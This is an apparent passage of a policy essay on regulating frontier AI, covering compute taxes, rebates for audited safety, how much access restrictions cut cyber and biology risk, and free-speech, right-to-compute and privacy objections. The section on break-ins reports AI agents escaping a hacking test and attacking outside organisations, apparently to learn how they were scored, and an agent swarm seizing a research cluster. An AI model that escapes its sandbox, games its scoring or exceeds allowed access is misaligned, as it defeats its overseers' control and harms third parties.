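Even a tax that isn't tied to safety might change how much developers invest in it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this with a mathematical model of a race between developers. In the paper, "safety tax" means the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one, not a government tax.

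In the model, the race works as follows:

1. Each company buys compute at the same price and divides it between performance and safety.
2. If it spends *X* units on performance, its performance is *p* = *B* × *X*^*β*.
3. If it spends *Y* units on safety, its safety is *s* = *A* × *Y*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.
4. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the companies' total performance.
5. Its safety, *s*, gives the odds that it avoids a disaster. If *s* is 9, the odds are nine to one, or 90%.
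6. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster. After a disaster nobody gets it, and all the companies suffer a loss.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the companies are, and *α* and *β* measure how much extra compute helps with safety and performance. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

When the companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. For example, a tax might make a company halve both kinds of spending. Spending less on safety makes the system more dangerous, but a less capable system is also easier to make safe. Together, the two formulas imply that *s* changes by a factor of 2^(*βθ* − *α*), so *s* rises only if *βθ* is greater than *α*.

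Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the company starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Halving its compute raises that chance to about 93% if *θ* is 2, but lowers it to about 88% if *θ* is 0.5. So the same tax can make AI safer or more dangerous depending on *θ*, which nobody has measured for frontier models.

A model that can recognise a test is harder to check, which suggests that *θ* is high. But Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless language models improved with size about as well as helpful ones did, which is some reason to think that *θ* is lower and that cheap compute could help safety keep up.

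They also modelled giving one company cheaper compute than its rival. A large enough discount makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because the favoured company is so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. This result assumes that the company wants only to win, not to build the most capable system it can. Such a discount would also leave one company in control of the technology, which has dangers the model leaves out.

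Small discounts are less reliable. When safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves, helping the weaker company narrows the gap between the two and gives both more reason to cut corners on safety. Helping the more safety-conscious company can also backfire, because its rival may take more risks to catch up. Wyden's higher rate for hyperscalers could have a similar effect to a discount for the weaker company if the cost were passed on to the leading developers but not to those behind them.

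Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of numbers but did not prove them. Companies in the model cannot leave the race. Everything also happens in one step, so the model leaves out one of the main arguments for slowing AI down, which is that researchers would have more time to learn how to make it safe. In his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen does not find price changes alone "an especially promising way to improve safety". He thinks a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

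### The economists' objections

In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht starts from the standard result that governments should not tax the things businesses use to make other things, because this raises costs along the supply chain and makes the whole economy less productive. Compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasts and fraud detection, so a tax on it would make all of them more expensive. He quotes a comparison between taxing compute and taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

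The usual exception to this rule is pollution. Economists who would not tax steel may well tax the coal a steelworks burns, because the smoke harms other people. Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle of taxing harm to others, but doubts that compute does harm on balance. Developers learn from one another, and users invent things the chipmaker never thought of, so he suggests that the correct tax might be negative. He is wary of such arguments in either direction, since people can claim side effects for whatever they like.

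This is a strong objection to taxing all compute, but a weaker one to taxing only the few largest training runs, because the benefits of weather forecasting do not make a dangerous run any safer. Albrecht also objects that nobody can define taxable compute without including laptops and video games. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would easily exclude them, though it would also miss small models with dangerous abilities. Faivre and Cen suggest going by companies' advertising instead, so that a company that sells its product as AI would pay tax on all its data-centre activity.

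*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a think tank that supports faster innovation, focuses on growth. American productivity grew by more than 3% in many years of the 1960s but is officially forecast to grow by only 1.4% a year over the next decade. ITIF hopes that AI will close some of the gap and fears that a tax would slow its spread, especially among small firms. It also argues that the tax base faces little risk. By its calculation, labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before revenue declined, and the share has fallen by only about 0.1% a year since the 1950s.

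A tax on AI would reduce economic growth. The loss rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 20% tax does about four times as much damage as a 10% one, and a 2% tax does very little. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose reducing the loss further by taxing tokens only when they reach the final consumer, so a company using AI to design drugs would pay nothing. They intend the tax to address economic risks rather than dangerous capabilities. It would be poorly suited to controlling those capabilities because most of the largest users would be exempt.

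ITIF does not discuss catastrophic risk, so its article can show that a tax has costs but not that they are too high. Some lost growth is worth accepting if a $1 billion tax prevents a training run with an expected harm of $10 billion, but not if the expected harm is $10 million.

Relocation is a more serious problem for safety. Albrecht and ITIF expect developers to build data centres in other countries, and ITIF says they are already looking in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The United States would then lose the tax and some of its ability to supervise the developers, while the danger remained. To address this, Irwin and colleagues propose charging the tax where people use the tokens, wherever the company keeps its model. The cloud provider would check the number of tokens, use an average if it could not count them, and as a last resort inspect the system from the inside.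 That would protect the revenue, but a developer could still train a dangerous model abroad without paying the tax.

Albrecht also says that the tax would raise little money. He cites the economist Anton Korinek, who agrees about the revenue even though he takes the threat to jobs seriously. This is a good argument against relying on a compute tax to pay everyone a basic income, but not against a tax meant for safety, because a Pigouvian tax is meant to reduce harm and can do that perfectly while raising almost nothing.

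### Rebates for verified safety work

The most promising change to these taxes would be to charge careful developers less. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue that tax policy could help correct the imbalance between companies' huge investments in capabilities and their small safety budgets. Senator Mark Warner would apply a similar idea to data centres, letting them keep bonus depreciation if they met a high enough environmental standard.

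Suppose a developer owes $1 billion for a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, and could halve the chance by spending $200 million on precautions. If the tax depends only on FLOP, the precautions don't reduce it. If an auditor confirms the lower risk and the tax falls to $500 million, the developer saves $300 million after paying for the precautions. Taxing audited risk also addresses part of the objection about growth, because the developer can lower its bill without building a smaller model.

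The size of the rebate still depends on officials' original guess about the risk. If they had put the chance at 1 in a million, the whole tax would be $10 million and the rebate $5 million, so the developer would not spend $200 million to get it. A government could avoid this by refunding a share of what companies spend on safety. If it refunded half, the developer would get back $100 million of its $200 million whatever the true risk was. But the refund would reward spending rather than results, and companies would have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

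Faivre and Cen consider tying tax exemptions to scores on published safety tests, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without much reducing the underlying risk. A regulator could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. The tax could pay for the skilled staff this would require.

As auditors improve, this kind of tax becomes more like a licence. An auditor who can measure a reduction in risk well enough to set a rebate can also advise an authority on whether to allow the run. But under the tax, a developer that fails the audit can still go ahead by paying the full amount.

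## Does restricting access reduce the danger?

Restricting who can use a model makes people safer only if it keeps out some of those who would do harm, they have no substitute that is nearly as good, and somebody makes use of the time before they get one. Suppose a rule turns away 60 of 100 would-be attackers, but 45 of those 60 switch to another model. The rule has stopped 15 attackers, perhaps only until a better substitute comes out. Vetting can keep out more attackers than a tax can, but that advantage shrinks if they can download a similar model.

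### How soon is there a substitute?

The most important substitutes are open-weight models, because nobody can check who uses them or take them back. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average that year. It combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when no closed model was clearly better.

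This method favors open-weight models, because it counts them as having caught up if they might plausibly be level. The gap grows to six months if an open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher. The researchers also warn that they may be understating the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones indicate.

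A model's lag in hacking can differ from its lag in general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The researchers therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. They trust the results from the longer attacks less because they have only a few such tests. They also didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

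In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The model came behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of building attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten both on an easier test called CyberGym, but leading models were already close to the highest possible score on that test, so it can no longer show which of them is best.

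These figures put a rough limit on how much time a restriction can gain. If the government restricts one company, that company's customers can switch to the nearest rival. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI found the two models to be at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which would make the gap 16 days.

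However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that this was true only of an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimates that the version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. So restricting one company might delay attackers by anything from a few weeks to four or five months. An attacker who switches to another American company also has to get around that company's safeguards.

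If the government restricts every American company, this can reduce the danger only until foreign open-weight models catch up, which takes four to seven months. Foreign developers may delay their releases too, but not necessarily for long. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime.

A restriction on users can keep working after those months have passed, because American developers keep improving their models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a model can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the attackers' model can. If American training halted instead, foreign developers who kept up their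 pace would catch up in four to seven months and could then move ahead.

### What does a model add for a hacker?

Even without a good substitute, a restriction prevents little harm if the model adds little to what attackers can already do. The best public evidence about hacking comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April.

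In July, American and British officials ran the same test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Completed, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
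| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models (by July) | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, which fits the other estimates of the lag. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. The strongest American models got much further, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

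The gap may be smaller for an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts are independent, nine attempts with a one-in-ten chance each are about as likely to produce at least one success as a single attempt with a six-in-ten chance. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs only about $46. But on a real network, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

The cyber range cannot measure that difference, because it has no active defenders and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended networks. This is still serious, because many real organisations have weak defences. But the test only compares models with one another. Without a comparison to criminals using older tools, it doesn't show how many attacks a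 restriction would prevent.

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build something that exploits it. Epoch AI's researchers found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building attacks, but they were much less sure that it was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. Part of the increase may be because Anthropic was giving its partners free use of the model to look for flaws.

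The sceptics' best example is curl, a free program for transferring data whose code many people and several AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. This agrees with Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable. So restricting the strongest model probably does more to stop people from building attacks than from finding flaws.

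Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe. When Epoch AI's researchers discussed this argument, the model had been available for only seven weeks, with its safeguards switched on. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weak evidence about what would happen if a company released a stronger model with no safeguards.

### What does a model add in a biology laboratory?

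The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, which is stronger than a test of a model's knowledge because it measures what people can do with the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

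The researchers gave 77 people the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

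So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

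The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It also shows the risk of relying on written tests, on which the same models had done very well. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI users would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

But the trial does not show that the models of late 2026 are safe, or that restricting them would be useless. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and averaged 23 prompts a day, and a more skilled user might get better answers. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

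They also suggest that trained scientists may gain more from AI than beginners do, because scientists can tell when an answer is wrong. If so, vetting biology users by professional credentials would exclude beginners but still admit the people who could do the most with the models. A background check might catch some dangerous scientists whom a credential check would miss.

Restricting the models used in the trial would achieve little today. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, the last OpenAI model to join the trial, at 150.0 for general ability, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6. These scores don't measure ability in biology specifically, but they suggest that anyone can now download a model roughly as capable as the best ones in the trial.

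### Break-ins that involved no customer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

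Rules about customers, including vetting, could not have prevented these break-ins, because the developers themselves were running the models. Licences that apply only at release and taxes on sales do not cover internal tests either. Compulsory testing before release could increase the danger if the tests are badly isolated, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see everything it can do.

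Rules on training and internal use can address the problem directly. They could require developers to cut test networks off from the internet, have outsiders check the isolation, limit how many agents work together and report any escape. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which also cover internal use, would partly achieve this. A ceiling on training runs would help only if it were low enough to prevent developers from building such capable agents.

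Restrictions on customers could also increase the danger from AI used inside the company. A company that cannot sell its new model has spare chips, which it can use to run more agents or train the next model sooner.

Outsiders still depend heavily on the companies for the facts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to make company staff answer questions under oath, including about a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI.

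### How people get around restrictions

Stealing the weights is the most damaging form of evasion, because the thief no longer needs an account and can remove the safeguards. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Companies like Anthropic keep the weights on their own servers, which makes such a leak less likely. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, but he offers no evidence. If it is, restrictions on customers have no effect on the most capable adversary, though they may still stop ordinary criminals.

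An attacker can also use somebody else's account, and checking the original customer's passport does not prevent this. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and reselling the access.

Distillation, or copying from a model's outputs, takes longer. People disagree about how much it has helped the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's progress, that the company is very good at its work.

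If foreign developers keep up mainly by copying, withholding the best American models from the public deprives them of the answers they would train on, and their lag might grow well beyond seven months. If they keep up mainly through their own skill, the restriction hardly slows them down. The lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but that alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

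Finally, a developer or its data centres can move to a country with looser rules. Some Chinese companies already do something similar by renting chips abroad that they cannot import. There is much less evidence of companies moving to escape safety rules, partly because few such rules have been strict enough to make moving worthwhile. Moving would be less attractive if the new country adopted similar rules, or if the developer still needed a licence to sell to American customers.

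### When is delay worth having?

Supporters of restrictions can accept that attackers will catch up and still argue that a few months are valuable if defenders use them well. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Firefox's developers used early access to repair their browser, and they write in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

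How much restricting access reduces the danger depends partly on how quickly customers install repairs. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws, its engineers can repair 100 a month using a restricted model, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. The engineers will have repaired 600 flaws by then, but if customers take three months to install each repair, only the first 300 repairs will be protecting them. Cutting the installation time to one month would raise that number to 500. Restricting the model for two more months would do the same, but would also keep honest users waiting.

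A published security fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that its models could often build working attacks from recent updates, which makes it much more dangerous than before to delay installing them. In October, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could do the same with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so attackers did not have to wait for a restricted American model.

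Software companies have traditionally dealt with this problem through secrecy. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That precaution works less well if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix. Delaying access to models therefore helps most when companies also release fixes quickly and install them automatically, and least with equipment that owners rarely update, such as the control systems of a small waterworks.

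A delay of a few months helps less against an engineered epidemic, because governments usually need years to build up vaccine factories and disease monitoring. They would have to maintain a restriction for much longer than the present lag between closed and open-weight models. They could take some useful steps sooner, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what customers are buying. A restriction gives governments a reason to make these preparations, but they would still have to carry them out.

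To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, the developers' own researchers need time. Wiblin argues for slowing the race while models are around the human level, so that companies have "breathing room" to test their models, check the work those models do and improve their methods for controlling them. Limiting customers' access doesn't give researchers that time if the company keeps training at full speed. The slowdown has to apply to training and internal use, and companies have to put more of their effort into safety while it lasts. It also has to cover foreign rivals. Otherwise, once the United States has used up its lead, someone else will train the models its developers postponed.

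## Do these restrictions violate liberty?

A restriction that reduces danger can still be wrong if it takes away a freedom people are entitled to. Critics of licences and quotas for AI appeal to free speech, privacy, independence from officials and a right to use one's own computers. Most of the people affected would never hurt anyone, so supporters can't justify the restrictions just by pointing out that a few users are dangerous.

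### Is a model a kind of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. American judges are most suspicious of prior restraint, which means having to get permission before speaking or publishing. When the state punishes speech afterwards, the public has already heard it and can judge whether the punishment was fair, but hardly anyone learns what a censor has blocked.

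In 1971 the US government asked the courts to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, and the usual test since then has been whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the order achieved little.

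Software entered this debate in the 1990s, when exporting strong encryption required a government licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that his source code, the version people write and read, was speech. They found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they gave no opinion on object code, the version a machine runs. The full court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling.

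Later courts accepted that source code can be speech but also considered what the code does. In 2001, for example, appeal judges upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe other cases that the government won, including one against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. Mark and Scher, who want to restrict dangerous models, try to work out how courts would treat AI. The answer may be different at each stage:

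- *Training.* Engineers write training algorithms partly for other engineers to read, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them. But a ceiling on the size of training runs would leave everyone free to publish their algorithms.
- *Publishing weights.* Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They compare weights to object code. This is less certain than they suggest, since the *Bernstein* judges left object code open and some developers publish weights so that others can study them.
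- *Selling access.* Here the users have the best claim. People write essays and campaign leaflets with a model's help, and the Supreme Court has long protected readers as well as speakers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect such text as human speech, without giving the model any rights of its own.

The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, goes further and argues that freedom of expression requires access to these tools. But it accepts that the real dangers of advanced AI may justify limited regulation.

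Even if judges treat all of this as speech, a licence can be lawful. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required of licensing schemes for speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained no standards or deadline, so it would have been hard to defend on this basis. The FRONTIER Act's rules on hearings and proof would be much easier to defend.

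Courts also judge a rule more strictly if it depends on what somebody says. A limit on computing power does not, so the government would need only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. A rule that tests whether a model explains how to make a virus depends on the content of the model's answers, so the government would probably need a compelling interest and could restrict little more speech than necessary.

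Defending these restrictions in court would be difficult but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a court would accept the risk of biological weapons more readily than the risk of losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

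The lawsuits of 2026 did not settle these questions. The legal-technology company Legion argued in its suit that the Fable order exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that the models fall under the exception for informational materials, which Harvard Law Review describes as meant to protect free access to information. Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 2026).

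Anthropic did win a case over a different order, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), free-speech groups argued that Anthropic's choices about what its model will and won't do are protected expression. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

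That ruling is about retaliation, so it doesn't show that a neutral licence would be unconstitutional. It does suggest that officials aren't allowed to punish a critic by refusing a licence. But a developer would have to prove that this was the officials' motive, which is much harder without a public statement like the one the defence secretary made on social media.

### A right to compute

Some state legislators want to protect computing itself, whether or not it is speech. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) relies on the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. If the state restricts the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes in a way that infringes those rights, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". According to the James Madison Institute's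 *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, this was the first law of its kind anywhere.

The Act defines computing resources broadly, to include software, networks and services as well as chips. It counts permits and tests as government restrictions, so a state licence for AI would have to meet the standard. An interest is compelling only if it is "of the highest order" and the state cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. The examples include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. They do not include catastrophes, but the list is open-ended, and a judge would be unlikely to consider preventing an epidemic less important than preventing a nuisance. The dispute would mainly be over whether a particular licence was necessary and narrow enough.

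| Restriction | Would Montana's Act block it? |
|---|---|
| A town forbids residents to own powerful AI chips | Probably |
| The state licenses every data centre with a hundred AI chips | Probably, unless it can show that smaller sites are a real danger |
| The state licenses only the very largest training runs | Perhaps not, if it has good evidence |
| Congress or a federal department requires a licence | No, because the Act binds only state and local government |
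| A developer refuses a customer | No, because the developer is not a government |

The words "lawful purposes" may also leave a gap. Legislators could make it a crime to train a large model without a permit, then argue that such training is not a lawful purpose. A judge might reject this argument because it would make the Act pointless, but the text does not clearly rule it out. A later legislature could also repeal the Act or add an exception.

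New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026 that also appealed to the right to privacy, as the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) shows. The bill did not become law, and by June it was in interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

Supporters of a right to compute mainly want to shift the burden of proof from citizens to officials. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* says that officials would have to show that a restriction is necessary, instead of citizens having to persuade them that a technology is lawful. Officials would also have to concentrate on "tangible, evidence-based threats".

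That is a sensible rule for most technologies, because legislators can correct a mistake after a few accidents. It works less well for a danger that might first appear as a catastrophe. If a model had a 1% chance of helping to start an epidemic, nobody could demonstrate that restricting it was necessary, but the restriction might still be well worth having. Much depends on whether judges would accept a well-supported estimate of risk or insist on proof of harm.

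### Living at an official's discretion

A slave with a kind master may be able to do as he likes, but he still isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, use this example to argue that freedom is more than being left alone. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in your choices.

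By this definition, a developer can be unfree even if it has a licence. If an official can withdraw the licence at any time without giving reasons, the developer has to stay on good terms with that official. Even without a threat, the developer may drop a lawsuit or avoid criticising a policy.

In June 2026, while its two newest models were off the market, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic may have meant it, but a company in that position would have good reason to say so anyway. In the same report, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said, "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company".

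Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, make a related criticism of how American presidents now govern the economy. They define presidential regulation as a president's use of his own powers to regulate "in ways not explicitly contemplated or directed by Congress" (quoted in Jotwell). Courts have become stricter with government agencies but still defer to presidents on foreign affairs, so a president has a reason to present an economic rule as a matter of national security. They find this kind of regulation "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

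This criticism was written before the June restrictions, but it describes them well. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies it to both the Anthropic order and the request to OpenAI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it troubling for the rule of law that so few facts about the Anthropic order were public.

The best reply is that a law need not dominate anyone if the people under it can contest how officials use it. So the safeguards courts require of licences for speech would help make an AI licence compatible with Pettit's idea of freedom. Congress should also decide what the authority may restrict and why. The authority should give written reasons and treat equally dangerous models alike, and its emergency orders should expire unless it justifies them again.

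Mark and Scher expect US courts to require clear authorisation from Congress for any broad AI licence, because the Supreme Court has required this for agency decisions on major economic questions since 2022. Judges can also overturn agency rules that are arbitrary or ignore the evidence.

These guarantees slow down rulemaking. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and send important rules to the White House for review, and Mark and Scher fear that AI will change faster than the rules can. They point out that an agency can skip public comment for rules on military or foreign affairs. But an agency that relied heavily on this exception would bring back much of the secrecy that Meyer and Sitaraman object to.

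Customers need some protection too. Legion had to fight an order addressed to another company, and the FRONTIER Act's hearings are for the developer. Giving major customers a brief opportunity to submit evidence would partly fix this.

The republican argument also counts against leaving AI unregulated. If a developer can decide by itself to run a training project that endangers millions of people, those people are subject to its discretion, however responsible its managers are. A security researcher who depends on a company's decision about trusted access is in the same position. Someone who cares about non-domination could therefore prefer a licence with strong guarantees to no licence.

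### Records of who asks what

Licensing users is much more intrusive than licensing developers or taxing tokens. A developer licence requires few personal records, and a token tax requires only token totals. To license users, somebody has to know who each user is and, if the licence limits what they may do, look at what they ask.

Mill's register recorded a buyer's name and reason for buying poison, but a log of conversations with an AI model may reveal a person's illnesses, debts, religious doubts and half-finished political arguments. People may avoid asking sensitive questions even if nobody ever reads the log. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court thought many people would be afraid to ask for it. A passport check might similarly deter somebody who is curious about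 how nerve gas works.

The next worry is what else the records might be useful for. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began partly because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. A government could now use AI to search millions of conversations, which would once have taken far too many people. The law offers limited protection. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount how a government committee in 1973 proposed a code for computerised records, and how Congress put its principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. The code had three rules that would suit a register of AI users:

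- There should be no secret databases.
- People should be able to see and correct their own records.
- Nobody should use the data for anything except its original purpose.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitoring system flags 90 of the attackers, along with one innocent user in a thousand. That puts about 100,000 innocent people under suspicion, or more than 1,100 for each attacker flagged. If a company monitors only the 5,000 users of a special hacking model at the same error rate, it wrongly flags about five.

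Privacy is a strong argument against licensing everyone who uses a chatbot, but a weaker one against checking a small group that wants unusually dangerous tools. The checks can also be made less intrusive. A separate organisation could verify a user's passport and issue a digital proof of this without telling the developer the user's name. The organisation would reveal the name only if a judge ordered it to. Developers could delete logs after a few months unless they had found signs of misuse. Deleting logs would make some slow investigations harder, and it would not protect users if a government secretly kept copies.

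### How much risk may people impose on others?

Supporters of restrictions answer all of these objections by arguing that nobody's liberty includes a right to put other people in grave danger. Mill's principle supports this view. But almost everything people do, including driving, creates some risk for others, so supporters need a way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

One approach is to compare the average harm a rule prevents with the burden it puts on each user. Suppose a rule stops half of all attackers, and the other half find a substitute. The table shows how common attackers must be among users for the rule to be worthwhile.

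| Harm one attacker would do | Identity check, costing each user $10 | Loss of access, costing each user $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 50 | Never worthwhile |
| $1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500,000 |

There is therefore no single probability of harm above which a restriction becomes legitimate. Even a tiny chance of a large enough harm can justify an identity check, but removing access completely requires much stronger evidence. Only the harm that a restriction would prevent counts in its favor. In the biology trial described earlier, beginners with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without it, so large estimates of that harm should be treated with caution.

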